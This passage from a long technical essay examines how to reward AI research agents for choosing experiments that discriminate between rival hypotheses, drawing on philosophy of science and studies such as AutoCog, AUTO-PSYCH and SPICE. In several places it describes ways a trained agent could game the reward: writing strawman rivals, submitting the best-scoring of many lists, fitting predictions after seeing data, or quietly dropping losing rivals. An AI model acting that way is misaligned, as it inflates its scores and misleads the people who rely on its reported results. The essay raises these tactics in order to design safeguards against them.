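A limit on uses is harder to set. In the 1,000-plan example, stopping after ten plans would cut the expected quirk from 2.3 to 1.1, but also cut the improvement in true quality by the same amount. A limit is therefore worthwhile mainly when further training would make the experiments worse, as it eventually did in some of the rubric studies. The withheld questions can show when that starts, so they are a better guide than a fixed number of uses.

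Bertran and colleagues also tested a way to detect overfitting. They had a model summarise an agent's strategy in at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) and gave the summary to a fresh agent that couldn't see the validation data. The fresh agent failed to reproduce the results at all 38 overfitted checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64. A designer could try this with a bank by giving a fresh agent a short account of how the trained one chooses experiments. If the method is sound, the fresh agent should do well. But a short rule such as "always run experiments like experiment 2" would also pass if the fresh agent faced the same bank, so the designer would have to score the fresh agent on withheld questions.

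### Do agent-written rivals avoid the problem?

If the agent writes new rivals for every question, it has no permanent list to overfit. If the lists were independent, their different biases would also tend to cancel out. But language models often return to the same few explanations, so their lists are unlikely to be independent. The explanations they always miss would bias every list in the same direction.

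An agent that writes its own rivals can also influence the quirk directly. If it keeps one experimental plan, writes 1,000 different lists of rivals for it, and submits the highest-scoring list, the score rises by 3.24 standard deviations under the same assumptions as before, although the plan is no better. With a fixed bank, the agent can only look for plans that happen to score too high against that bank. When it writes the rivals, training can also lead it to write lists that inflate its plans' scores more often.

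Progress is hard to measure when an agent writes its own rivals. If the average reward doubles during training, the agent may be designing better experiments or writing weaker rivals, and the reward alone can't show which. The self-reported scores in Hambardzumyan and colleagues' study had a similar problem, and a fixed, hidden test run by an outside program solved much of it. A designer who lets the agent write its own rivals would therefore still need withheld questions with rivals from another source, at least to check whether the training is working.

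## What does a fixed set miss when the agent's ideas go beyond the published literature?

An agent scored against a fixed bank earns credit only for telling apart explanations that someone wrote down before the freeze date. Suppose an agent testing A thinks of N, a rival that nobody has published. In experiment 5, A and L both predict "yes" with probability 0.20, while N predicts it with probability 0.90. If A and N are equally likely, the experiment has an expected gain of 0.397 bits, about six times what experiment 2 gains between A and L. But if the bank lists only L as a rival, the agent earns nothing for running experiment 5, because A and L make the same prediction.

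How much this matters depends on what the bank controls.

| Arrangement | Reward for experiment 5 (bits) |
|---|---|
| Bank lists L, and the agent tests A | 0 |
| Bank lists L, and the agent tests N instead | 0.397 |
| Closed bank of A and L | 0, and the agent may not test N |
| Bank lists L and N, with equal weights for all three hypotheses | 0.350 |
| Agent writes the rivals and lists only N | 0.397 |

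If the bank supplies only the rivals, the agent can recover the reward by proposing N as its own hypothesis, but it then has to drop A. If the agent also writes N's prediction, the designer will struggle to tell N from a strawman such as S.

N can matter even if it is unlikely. If it had a 5% chance of being true and A and L split the rest, experiment 5 would still gain 0.077 bits, more than experiment 2 gains between A and L. But the bank doesn't have to contain N itself, only a rival that predicts 0.90 in experiment 5, even if its mechanism is quite different. An agent scored against a bank of varied explanations can therefore be rewarded for the right experiments even if all the explanations are wrong. The risk of missing those experiments is greatest when every entry shares an assumption that N rejects.

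An agent that writes its own rival hypotheses would earn the 0.397 bits only if it thought of N. In the puzzle experiments, even the strongest models missed at least a fifth of the valid explanations.

### How likely is it that the right explanation is missing?

The physicist Pierre Duhem raised this problem about experiments meant to decide between two theories of light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes him asking whether light had to be either a swarm of projectiles or a vibration: "is it forbidden to be anything else at all?" Quantum theory later described light as neither.

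The philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned the worry into an argument about choosing the best explanation. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, which he co-wrote, set it out roughly as follows:

1. Scientists can choose only among the explanations they have come up with.
2. Even if the best possible explanation is usually true, the best one on their list may not be the best possible.
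3. To conclude that it is true, they therefore need a further premise, that no explanation they failed to come up with is as good.

Comparing the listed explanations with each other can't support that further premise. If A beats L in every experiment, the agent has learned that A is the better of the two, but every explanation on the list, including A, could still be wrong.

Kyle Stanford, another philosopher, argued in a 2006 book that bad lots are common. His argument is historical:

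1. In almost every field, scientists have repeatedly been able to think of only one or a few theories that their evidence supported well.
2. Later scientists found radically different theories that the same evidence supported just as well.
3. The earlier scientists hadn't considered these theories and rejected them. They hadn't thought of them.
4. Scientists today are probably in the same position.

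Stanford's examples include the succession of theories of motion from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to modern physics. If he is right, even a bank that perfectly covers today's literature will often lack a serious rival. The missing rival will fit existing data about as well as the listed ones, so only a new experiment could separate them. But his argument is about fundamental theories of nature, so it gives less reason to expect a radically new explanation of why customers leave a shop.

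Philip Kitcher answered worries of this kind with "give us a rival explanation", after which scientists can consider whether it is serious. That seems a reasonable rule for deciding what to believe, but using a frozen bank breaks it, because any rival the agent produces is left out without being considered.

A more useful reply for a designer comes from Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, who argues that the risk varies between theories. Let $q$ be the probability that no serious rival exists, judged before anyone looks, and $d$ the probability that scientists would have found one by now if it did. If they have found none, the probability that none exists is

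$$\frac{1}{1+(1-d)\left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right)}.$$

If $q$ is 0.3, the probability rises to 0.68 when the field has searched well enough for $d$ to be 0.8, but only to 0.35 when $d$ is 0.2. Dellsén thinks $d$ depends on such things as how long scientists have accepted a theory and how they organise their work. A bank for an old and much-studied question therefore deserves more trust than one for a question that arose last year. A large field can still have a low $d$ if everyone in it searches in the same direction.

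Other philosophers have tried to show that the bad lot argument fails outright, and Dellsén examines the main attempts in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*. Peter Lipton argued that scientists can rank theories reliably only if their background beliefs are mostly true. Those beliefs came from earlier rounds of proposing and ranking theories, so he concluded that scientists must be good at proposing true ones. Dellsén replies that "reliably" could mean ranking theories correctly by the evidence or by their truth. Geologists who preferred the theory of fixed continents to Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift ranked the two correctly on the evidence they had, but still put the worse theory first. Ranking by evidence doesn't require true background beliefs, and nobody can rank directly by truth.

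Jonah Schupbach objected that one can't blame a method of inference for bad inputs. Dellsén answers with a version of van Fraassen's example, in which someone hears scratching and little feet in the wall and their cheese disappears. They consider a prank, a hallucination and living cheese, but not a mouse. The prank is the best explanation on the list, yet they shouldn't believe it. Blame hardly matters for a designer, because the designer chooses the inputs.

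Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, accepts that the simple rule fails and adds a condition. Before inferring that the best explanation is true, a person needs justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which usually means waiting until late in an inquiry. Magnus (2009) thinks Stanford's problem explains well why science falls short when it does, but doesn't give reason to doubt every theory. Both positions suggest judging each bank separately. If the designer has no evidence that a bank is nearly complete, A's victory over its entries is only weak evidence that A is true.

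### A system that discarded its starting theories

*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* describes AutoCog, which does well only by going beyond its starting list of theories. In its experiments, participants see several experts' ratings of two made-up products, along with each expert's accuracy, and choose the better product. Textbooks give three accounts of how people do this. Under take-the-best, they follow the most accurate expert who rates the products differently. Under tallying, they count how many experts favour each product. Under the weighted-additive theory, they weight each rating according to the expert's accuracy and add up the results for each product.

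AutoCog starts with two theories, each defended by an agent that designs one experiment per cycle. A program simulates both theories to check that 25 participants would be enough to tell them apart, and AutoCog then runs the experiments with people recruited online. Another agent compares the results with the theories' predictions, and AutoCog revises or replaces the weaker theory. Each human study ran for five cycles.

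In one of the two studies, the ratings ran from zero to a maximum, and the researchers supplied take-the-best and tallying as the starting theories. AutoCog discarded both within two cycles. It ended with a theory of diminishing returns, in which a one-point difference counts for more between low ratings than between high ones. Across the study's ten experiments, AutoCog's final two theories predicted people's choices with an average squared error of 0.018, compared with 0.138 for the starting two.

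This theory gives a real example of experiment 5. Suppose four experts rate one product 1, 4, 2 and 2, and another 0, 5, 2 and 2. Each product leads by one point with one expert. If those two experts are equally accurate, tallying and the weighted-additive theory both predict an even split, so the reward for telling those two theories apart would be zero. The theory of diminishing returns predicts that most people will choose the first product, because going from 0 to 1 matters more than going from 4 to 5.

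The researchers then registered three predictions and tested them on new participants. On pairs of products built to separate the new theory from each textbook theory, people's choices matched the new theory more often, by 26 percentage points over the weighted-additive theory, 27 over take-the-best and 36 over tallying. When each product led the other by the same amount, one where ratings were low and the other where they were high, people chose the one that led at the low ratings 58% of the time. The third prediction, that adding the same amount to the ratings would weaken people's preferences, got weaker support. The share choosing the expected product fell from 77.4% to 74.5%, but the 95% interval for the difference, −0.3 to 6.1 points, includes zero.

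The head-to-head tests also left out the closest rival to diminishing returns, AutoCog's other surviving theory. This threshold theory held that people treat each rating as either good enough or not, and it fitted the ten experiments as well as diminishing returns did. Before testing diminishing returns against only the textbook theories, the researchers had preferred it because 20% of its predictions were close to an even split, compared with 54% of the threshold theory's.

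How far AutoCog went beyond the literature is also debatable. Take-the-best and tallying ignore the size of a rating, so they were always likely to do badly once sizes varied, and AutoCog's first replacement for take-the-best was the weighted-additive theory, a textbook theory. The researchers note that diminishing sensitivity is central to prospect theory, a well-known account of risky choices, so a broad expert panel might have listed something similar. The study is good evidence that a list of two theories was too short, but weaker evidence that a carefully built bank would have failed.

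In the other human study, with yes/no ratings, AutoCog settled on a theory in which people exaggerate or flatten the differences between the experts' accuracies. Two other teams had independently reached an equivalent model, but it became public only after the training cutoff of AutoCog's language model. A later version of a bank frozen before the model became public could have added it. Whether an idea goes beyond the literature therefore depends partly on when the bank was frozen and partly on how much of the idea was already published, as with Google's Co-Scientist, which combined published clues about phages.

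Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *AUTO-PSYCH*, gave their system a longer starting list of four theories, adapted from the literature, of why some sequences of coin flips look more random than others. In each of three separate runs with human participants, the system found a theory that fitted better than all four, though only slightly better in one run. On the combined data, the best new theory explained 66% of the variation in people's choices between sequences, compared with 56% for the best of the original four.

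### Experiments chosen where wrong theories disagree

When the right explanation is missing, rewarding disagreement may also lead an agent to collect misleading data. In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman simulated groups of five or ten scientists exploring an artificial world. The study appeared in the journal *Collective Intelligence* in February 2026, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026).

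Each observation in this world had 20 or 100 properties, some of them related. A scientist set one property, recorded some or all of the others, and trained a small neural network to compress each observation into three or six numbers and then reconstruct it. The network was the scientist's theory, and a smaller reconstruction error meant a better one. Scientists following the disagreement strategy compared two theories on data they already had, looked for observations where the predictions differed most, and collected new data nearby. Others sought confirmation, refutation, novelty or a mixture, or chose at random.

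Across 9,060 simulations, groups that chose at random learned the most accurate theories of the whole world. Disagreement came fifth of the seven strategies, and confirmation came last. But the order almost reversed when the researchers tested each group's theories only on data that group had collected, with confirmation looking best and random choice and novelty looking worst. The theory-driven groups appeared to succeed because they had gathered narrower data, which were easier to explain. Giving each scientist up to 100 random observations at the start didn't change the ranking.

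These scientists made their own theories, so the result doesn't favour agent-written rivals over a fixed bank. With either source, an agent rewarded for disagreement will run experiments where the available theories differ, and may never look where they are all wrong.

The model has several weaknesses as a guide to research agents. Its discriminating experiments were crude because a scientist could look only near existing observations and controlled only one property, whereas an agent maximising expected gain would search all the available experiments. Dubova and colleagues also scored theories on representative samples of the whole world, which they acknowledge suits random sampling and gives no credit for specialising.

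The blogger Jessica, in *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, points out that random sampling requires a defined set of possible experiments, and that choosing the set takes some theory. Drawing a random dose between 0 and 100 milligrams is easy, but defining a random experiment in biology is much harder. Dubova replied in the comments that perfectly theory-free experiments are probably unattainable, but that perfect attempts at falsification may be too. Another reader recalled a dispute in economics where supporters of a theory of how people play games kept choosing games in which it predicted well, while opponents chose games in which it failed. This led some researchers to test the theory on randomly selected games.

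Perhaps the most important limitation is that the small networks almost certainly couldn't represent the artificial world exactly, so the right theory was never available. Statisticians call such a set of models misspecified, which *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) defines as having no choice of parameters that can reproduce the real relationship. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) compared experiments chosen for their information value with experiments chosen at random. When the set contained the true model, the informative experiments reduced error faster, but both methods ended up equally accurate. When the set didn't contain it, the informative experiments produced models that generalised worse than those from random experiments.

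If a researcher is sure that a drug's effect rises in a straight line with the dose, the most informative doses to test are the lowest and the highest. Testing only those two can't reveal that the effect peaks in the middle. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) explains that a wrong model does extra damage in experimental design because the researcher uses it to choose the data as well as to interpret them.

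In *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research* (2023), Musslick, Hewson and colleagues, including Dubova, tested a setup closer to a fixed bank. They simulated people performing four psychological tasks and fitted the same two kinds of statistical model throughout, one of which allowed the experimental factors to interact. Choosing experiments where the two models disagreed most gave worse predictions than random choice in all four tasks, with errors 1% to 39% higher. Seeking experiments on which the model would fail worked better than random choice in one task and worse in three. The researchers attribute the poor results to sampling too few kinds of condition. Two similar models are an extreme case of a fixed bank, and neither could fully match the simulated people.

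Dubova herself says it is too early for scientists to give up carefully designed experiments. For a discrimination reward, these studies support the narrower precaution of judging an agent's theories partly on experiments that neither the agent nor the bank selected. A small amount of randomness may not be enough to produce good theories, since the theory-driven scientists in the main simulations already chose their first ten experiments, and 10% of the later ones, at random.

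### A catch-all entry

A designer who suspects that a bank is incomplete can add a catch-all entry that covers all unlisted explanations. If the catch-all has a 20% chance of being true, A and L share the other 80%, so ruling out L alone can't make A certain.

The catch-all has no predictions of its own. Lipton made a similar proposal in reply to van Fraassen, suggesting that scientists compare a hypothesis with its plain denial. Dellsén objects with the example of someone who comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables, all of which "someone broke in" explains. Its denial, "nobody broke in", explains none of them. In the reward formula, the catch-all's prediction would be the average of what all the unlisted explanations predict, weighted by how likely each is. Calculating that average requires a list of those explanations, which the designer doesn't have.

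The designer could write 0.50 for everything. The table shows what happens if the catch-all has a 10% weight and A and L split the rest.

| | Experiment 1 (bits) | Experiment 2 (bits) | Experiment 5 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and L only | 0.004 | 0.067 | 0 |
| With a catch-all predicting 0.50 | 0.055 | 0.061 | 0.028 |

Experiment 5 now gets some reward, but experiment 1 gets nearly as much as experiment 2, which is the same fault the "no effect" rival had. The rewards also depend on a number the designer invents. For experiment 5, a value of 0.90 would give a reward of 0.145 bits, and 0.20 would give zero. It seems safer to leave the catch-all out of the reward and use it only to limit how confident anyone may be in A.

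Someone still has to set its weight, and people are bad at judging what a list omits. In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this with fault trees, branching diagrams of the ways something can go wrong. They asked people to estimate how often different faults keep a car from starting. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. On average, people attributed 7.8% of failures to the seventh branch.

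Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had attributed 39% of failures to those three, so the share for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%. It rose to only 14%, because people gave most of the 39% to the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

Experts who set the catch-all's weight while looking at the bank would probably also set it too low. A designer could instead estimate the weight from a sample of similar questions, by listing the explanations published ten years ago and counting how often the list lacked the one scientists now accept. Even that count would be too low if some of today's accepted explanations are wrong.

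### An alarm for when nothing fits

Updating the weights won't show that every entry is wrong. Suppose the agent runs experiment 5 ten times and gets nine "yes" results. A and L both gave "yes" a probability of 0.20, so each keeps its weight of one half. But under either hypothesis, at least nine "yes" results in ten would occur only about four times in a million. A program that tests each entry's fit separately would detect that both fit poorly.

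After each experiment in Prystawski and colleagues' system, one agent invents eight statistics that might expose a flaw in the best theory so far. The system calculates them for the real data and for data simulated from that theory. When a statistic differs significantly between the two, another agent sees the result and proposes new theories. Removing this whole stage made the system noticeably worse at recovering known theories from simulated data, but the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of detecting flaws from the benefit of proposing more theories.

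With eight tests and a 5% threshold, at least one would raise a false alarm about a third of the time if the tests were independent. That does little harm when a false alarm only prompts more ideas, which must then fit the data. It would matter more if the agent were rewarded for setting off the alarm, because a badly run experiment can also produce data that no theory fits. The designer should therefore repeat the experiment before changing the bank.

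An alarm also depends on the agent running the right experiment. If the bank contains only L, an agent testing A has no reason to run experiment 5. If N is true and, like A, predicts "yes" with probability 0.70 in experiment 2, then after 20 runs of that experiment with 14 "yes" results, the probability of A against L would be 0.975. A's prediction would match the results exactly, so no alarm would sound. Choosing some experiments at random would give the alarm a chance to catch such cases. This might take fewer random experiments than learning a good theory does, because one strong misfit is enough for an alarm, but that is only a guess.

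### Scheduled updates

An alarm can show the designer that something is missing, but not what to add. Regular updates can supply explanations published since the freeze date, but finding them means searching many papers. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), from the preprint server arXiv, reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. In October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, but Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose to 42,152. At that rate, a bank frozen for six months would miss about 250,000 papers on arXiv alone.

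These figures overstate how fast explanations go out of date. Most of the papers will have nothing to do with a given question, and arXiv's moderators were seeing more thin, narrow papers. It would be better to measure how many new explanations each update adds to a bank, and how often a new entry changes which experiment earns the most reward. If several updates in a row change nothing, the designer can update the bank less often.

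The choice of sources for a bank can matter more than how often it is updated. Dubova and colleagues' study circulated as a preprint in 2022 but didn't appear in a journal until 2026. A bank limited to journal articles would have lacked it for more than three years, however often the designer updated it. Accepting preprints shortens the delay but lets in more unchecked ideas.

For some questions, any fixed schedule for updating the bank will be too slow. Prystawski and colleagues collected the data for each experiment in 25 to 48 minutes, so an agent could move beyond its starting list in a day. For these questions, it makes more sense to update the bank after a confirmed alarm.

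Each update also changes what the scores mean. Adding N to a bank that held only L would raise the reward for experiment 5 from zero to 0.350 bits without any improvement in the agent. The designer should therefore score the same agent against both versions when the bank changes, and compare later agents only with scores from the new version. Even with frequent updates, N could not enter the bank until someone published it, unless the designer allowed the agent to propose it.

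## Can published and agent-written rivals be combined in one reward?

A designer can let both published and agent-written rivals count towards the reward. A fixed set of published rivals leaves out good ones that nobody has published, while an agent that writes its own list can fill it with strawmen. A combined reward therefore needs a rule for deciding which of the agent's rivals count.

The agent could add rivals to a published list, or earn credit for its own rivals only after it has dealt with the published ones. It could write rivals only from documents it cites, or a separate model or person could decide which rivals to admit. Nobody seems to have trained a research agent under any of these rules, so the evidence comes from worked calculations, from systems that use rivals to choose experiments but don't train on the reward, and from a training method that uses exam questions.

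### Checking a rival against past results

All four rules work better if a program also checks each rival against existing data. Suppose someone has already run experiment 1 ten times and got eight "yes" results. A hypothesis that predicts "yes" with probability $p$ gives that record a probability of

$$p^8(1-p)^2.$$

For A this is 0.0043, and for S it is 0.0000000081, so A fits the record 531,441 times better.

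| Hypothesis | Prediction for experiment 1 | Fit to the record, relative to A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 |
| L | 0.85 | 1.42 |
| S | 0.10 | 1/531,441 |
| N, if it predicts 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.42 |
| N, if it predicts 0.50 | 0.50 | 1/4.4 |
| N, if it predicts 0.20 | 0.20 | 1/2,627 |

L fits slightly better than A, because eight in ten is closer to 85% than to 90%. N's score depends only on what it predicts for the same ten runs, with no bonus or penalty for being new.

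The program multiplies each hypothesis's starting weight by its fit and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose A and L start with 45% each and the agent adds S and N with 5% each. N predicts 0.85 in experiment 1 and makes the same prediction as A for experiment 2. S makes the same prediction as A and L for experiment 5.

| | Experiment 1 (bits) | Experiment 2 (bits) | Experiment 5 (bits) |
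|---|---|---|---|
| No past results | 0.107 | 0.063 | 0.077 |
| After eight "yes" results in ten runs of experiment 1 | 0.004 | 0.066 | 0.093 |

Without the record, experiment 1, which tests the strawman, earns the highest reward. Adding the record lowers the weight of S to about one in 12 million, and the highest reward then goes to experiment 5, which tests the agent's good idea.

The first row shows that the program can't separate a bold rival from a foolish one without past data. The data also have to come from an experiment for which the hypotheses make different predictions. For example, seven "yes" results in ten runs of experiment 2 would fit A only 1.24 times better than S.

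A low starting weight limits the damage in the meantime. A single "yes" in experiment 1 cuts the weight of S from 5% to 0.6%, so the agent can't earn much from S for long. But it could keep adding new strawmen, so the designer should limit the total starting weight the agent can assign over a whole campaign.

Some strawmen will pass however long the record is. Suppose the agent proposes that A is right except on Tuesdays, when experiment 1 usually gives "no". If none of the ten runs was on a Tuesday, this rival fits the data exactly as well as A. With a starting weight of 5%, it would make a Tuesday run of experiment 1 worth about 0.09 bits. Nothing in the data counts against this rival, so rejecting it requires a judgement about which explanations are reasonable.

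The agent could also look at the results of past experiments first and then write predictions to match. Murphy warns of a similar problem in his Model Discovery Agent, where a language model proposes an equation and a range for each of its constants. If the model chooses a narrow range after seeing the data, the equation can look better supported than it is. To guard against this in a discrimination reward, an outside model could write each rival's predictions for past experiments from a description of the procedure, with the results removed.

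### Adding to a published list

The simplest combined design starts with the bank and lets the agent extend it:

1. A and the published rivals share 90% of the starting weight.
2. The agent can submit rivals at any time, and these share the other 10% for the whole campaign.
3. An outside model writes what each rival predicts for past experiments and for any experiment the agent proposes.
4. A program groups rivals that make the same predictions, and reweights the whole list by fit after every result.
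5. The reward for an experiment is its expected gain over the whole list.

A rival added late has its starting weight multiplied by its fit to the full record, as if it had been on the list from the beginning. The 10% allowance also gives the agent a reason to be selective about the rivals it adds, because a strawman uses up weight that the agent might later need for N.

Murphy's system extends its list in a similar way, but without training the language model on the result. When the fit is poor, it prompts the model for six more equations, showing it where the current ones go wrong. It then weights old and new equations by the same rule. Each extra constant in an equation divides the equation's weight by the square root of the number of measurements, which is a factor of 5 after 25 measurements, so an equation can't get the highest weight just by being flexible enough to fit anything.

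Murphy compared this growing list with a fixed list of nine textbook mechanisms on 57 simulated reactions. After 15 measurements, the share of runs with accurate predictions was 33.3 percentage points higher with the growing list (95% interval 22.8 to 43.9). The difference was 39.6 points on the 48 reactions whose mechanism wasn't on the textbook list. On the other nine, both lists led to accurate predictions in every run, so the extra equations didn't reduce accuracy there.

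This is the best evidence for letting a model add to a published list. But the growing list also included the model's initial proposals, so the comparison doesn't show how much the later additions contributed. A discrimination reward would also give the model an incentive to propose weak equations, which it didn't have here.

On twelve of the reactions, Murphy also compared two ways of choosing experiments, and choosing those on which the equations disagreed left about a third as much prediction error as choosing at random. The result was the reverse in several simulations where the list could never contain the right theory. Being able to extend the list may explain the difference, although the tasks differed in other ways too.

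Murphy's trigger for new proposals uses the median error across experiments. A designer should avoid copying this, because a single striking failure among many good fits may not set off the trigger. If the agent ran experiment 5 once and got a surprising result, the system might not request N until after several more surprises.

Kabra and colleagues provide a rougher comparison with LLM-AutoSciLab, in which language models write all the candidate equations. One of their baselines chose experiments similarly but used a fixed, hand-written library of mechanisms. The table shows how often each found the right form of the equation.

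| Reactions | Fixed library | Model-written candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77.8% | 55.6% |
| Medium | 19.2% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 0% | 42.9% |
| All | 31.6% | 35.1% |

The library did better on standard mechanisms and the model-written candidates did better on unusual ones, as one would hope when combining the two. But judging by the percentages, the library was tested on only 3 hard reactions and the other system on 21, so the library's zero is weak evidence and the overall figures cover different mixes of tasks. The two systems also differed in more than their candidates. Like Murphy's, this system doesn't train its models on the disagreement score.

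Kabra and colleagues' system has a useful rule for when to stop asking the model for candidates. It requests them in batches of five, groups them by mathematical form, and stops when another batch barely changes the variety of forms, or after 20 candidates. This can show when the model has started to repeat itself, but not whether it has missed anything.

When Murphy reran the same system with few measurements, he found a flaw in how it chose its final equation. It scored some equations on the data used to fit them and others on separate data, which favoured equations that had overfitted. With ten measurements, scoring them all on the same separate data cut the error about ninefold. A program that compares published and agent-written rivals could easily make the same mistake, because the agent may have written its rivals to fit data that the published authors never saw.

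### Dealing with the published rivals first

A stricter design gives reward for agent-written rivals only after the agent has made progress against the bank of published rivals. This stops the agent from avoiding L by writing easier rivals.

The designer has to apply the condition to the whole campaign, not to each experiment. Experiment 5 earns no reward for telling A from L, so if every experiment first had to succeed against the bank, the agent would never earn a reward for testing N.

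One workable condition is that the odds between A and each serious published rival reach 20 to 1 in either direction. If only odds in A's favor counted, an agent whose results favored L over A could never earn credit for a new idea. If A is right, reaching those odds against L takes roughly 16 runs of experiment 2.

A less demanding condition would require the agent to first run five experiments that each achieve at least 80% of the best available gain against the bank. Experiment 2 would count, but experiment 1 would not because it achieves only 6%. The condition doesn't depend on the experiments' results, so unlucky results can't delay the agent. However, it is practical only if a program can search the possible experiments for the best available gain.

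Either condition delays good ideas. If N is true, the agent may spend 16 runs finding out which of two wrong explanations is better. Once the agent has met the condition, it can still list S, which is not a serious rival, so the designer also needs the check against past results.

The odds might also never reach 20 to 1, because some rivals make the same predictions as A in every experiment the agent can run. *LLM-IDEA* describes a way to detect a related problem, in which the data can't determine some of an equation's constants. A program with no language model calculates how the equation's predictions change as each constant varies, and looks for a combination of changes that leaves all the predictions the same. If there is one, the program checks whether this is true of every permitted experiment or only of the ones already run.

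In a test on 62 systems of equations, the planned experiments could determine the constants in 60. Of the other two, one needed an extra starting condition, and no permitted experiment would have helped with the other, an electrical circuit. The method deals with the constants in a given equation, so a bank of verbal theories would need a different check, such as comparing predictions across all available experiments. The designer could then exempt any rival that no experiment can separate from A.

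*LLM-IDEA* also gives an example of a scoring rule that doesn't account for this problem. In two simulated worlds from a physics benchmark, the top grade for an explanation required a distinction that no permitted experiment could make. All 15 models that predicted those worlds accurately failed the explanation grade, compared with 5 of 9 in worlds without this problem.

### Requiring a document for each rival

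The designer can instead let the agent write rivals, but only ones drawn from documents. For each rival, the agent submits a passage and a short statement of the explanation. A program checks that the passage exists and that its date is acceptable. A separate model, which isn't given the agent's argument, checks that the passage proposes the explanation, then works out what the explanation predicts.

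This rule lets the agent use far more rivals than a bank could list in advance and keeps out inventions such as a gene that doesn't exist. L would pass. S would also pass if it came from an old paper, so the designer would still have to weight rivals by fit. N would fail because nobody has published it. The designer could relax the rule and accept a separate source for each part of a mechanism, but then someone would have to judge whether the parts make sense together.

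The nearest controlled comparison is *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which trained language models on questions they wrote themselves. In one role, the model read a document and wrote a question with an answer taken from it. In the other, it tried to answer without seeing the document. The question-writer was rewarded most when the answers were right half the time, which encouraged questions that were neither trivial nor impossible.

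The table gives average scores on eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The fixed question-writer was a larger model that also read documents but didn't learn during training.

| Starting model | Before training | Self-invented questions | Fixed question-writer with documents | Trained question-writer with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
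| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

All four models did best with documents and a question-writer that kept learning. A fixed question-writer beat self-invented questions for the two smaller models but did worse than them for the two larger ones. The fixed question-writer still wrote new questions from documents throughout training, so it isn't equivalent to a fixed bank of questions.

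The self-invented questions came from an earlier method that also used a different reward and had no reliable answers to check against. A cleaner test removed the documents from Liu and colleagues' method, which lowered the smallest Qwen model's score from 43.9 to 40.7.

The reward mattered about as much. When the researchers kept the documents but gave the question-writer a higher reward the more often the answers were wrong, the score fell from 44.9 to 40.7. A citation rule is therefore unlikely to make up for a reward that encourages the wrong thing.

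The choice of documents also affected what the model learned. A model trained only on mathematical documents scored 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning, while one trained only on general documents scored 44.4 and 37.0. An agent that can cite only one field's papers would probably become better at testing that field's explanations.

Exam questions are only an analogy for rivals, because a program can check the model's answer to a question against the answer in the document. A document can show that somebody proposed L, but not whether L is true, and often not what L predicts for a new experiment. Difficulty is also a poor guide to a rival's value, because the rival that is hardest to separate from A may just be A reworded, whereas an exam question that the model gets right half the time is good practice.

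Liu and colleagues' program also accepted any question in the right format, without checking that the answer followed from the passage. If a citation rule were that loose, an agent could cite a real paper for an explanation the paper doesn't contain.

### Letting someone else decide

The Tuesday rival fits the data, and an agent that searched long enough could probably find a passage to cite for it. A separate reviewer, either a model or a person, could reject it as absurd. In this design, the reviewer sees the rival, its predictions and the past results, but not the agent's case for it. The reviewer checks whether the rival predicts something that no listed hypothesis does, fits the past results and has a reasonable mechanism, then admits it, rejects it or leaves it undecided. The designer has to decide beforehand what happens to undecided rivals.

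Undecided verdicts can be very common. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* (2026) tested whether language models could filter out false scientific claims by having some models propose claims and others criticise them. It covered five models and three kinds of task, including checking biomedical claims and judging whether an idea was new. Critics often answered "Uncertain", which left many true claims unconfirmed. In many conditions, the share of accepted claims that were false could not be calculated.

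The direction of the error depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious, while GPT-5.4 accepted nearly everything, and 75% of the claims it accepted were false. Newer models may do better, but replacing the reviewing model could still turn a filter that is too strict into one that is too lenient, even with the same instructions. Asking models to refine their own work raised the share of false claims for every model tested.

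In the running example, treating "undecided" as a rejection would keep N out, and experiment 5 would earn nothing, as under a fixed bank. Treating it as an admission would let in S whenever there were no past data. A compromise is to admit undecided rivals with a small weight. But with A, L and N on the list and no past results, N needs a weight of a little over 4% before experiment 5 earns more than experiment 2. At 1%, experiment 5 earns only 0.016 bits.

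The designer can measure how strict a reviewer is by removing some published rivals from the bank and submitting them, unlabeled, among known strawmen. Even a fairly accurate reviewer may admit mostly weak rivals if the agent submits enough weak ones. If 10 of every 100 proposals are serious, a reviewer that admits 90% of the serious ones and 20% of the rest would let in 9 serious rivals and 18 weak ones. Training would make this worse, because the agent would learn to write more of the kinds of weak rivals that get through.

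People would probably be harder to fool, but they can't review every proposal in a training run with thousands of campaigns. They could judge the undecided cases in a single research project, or check a sample of a model's verdicts during training.

### Keeping every rival on record

Under any of these designs, the agent could resubmit a rejected rival in new words or quietly drop one it was losing to. A permanent record makes both easier to detect. Takahara and Mizoguchi built one, called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, for the agent that studied crystal structures. That agent can't delete or overwrite an entry. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only if its probability is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if at most 0.2. It can refine or merge hypotheses only once they have some evidence or a verdict, so it can't generate a string of variants from an untested idea.

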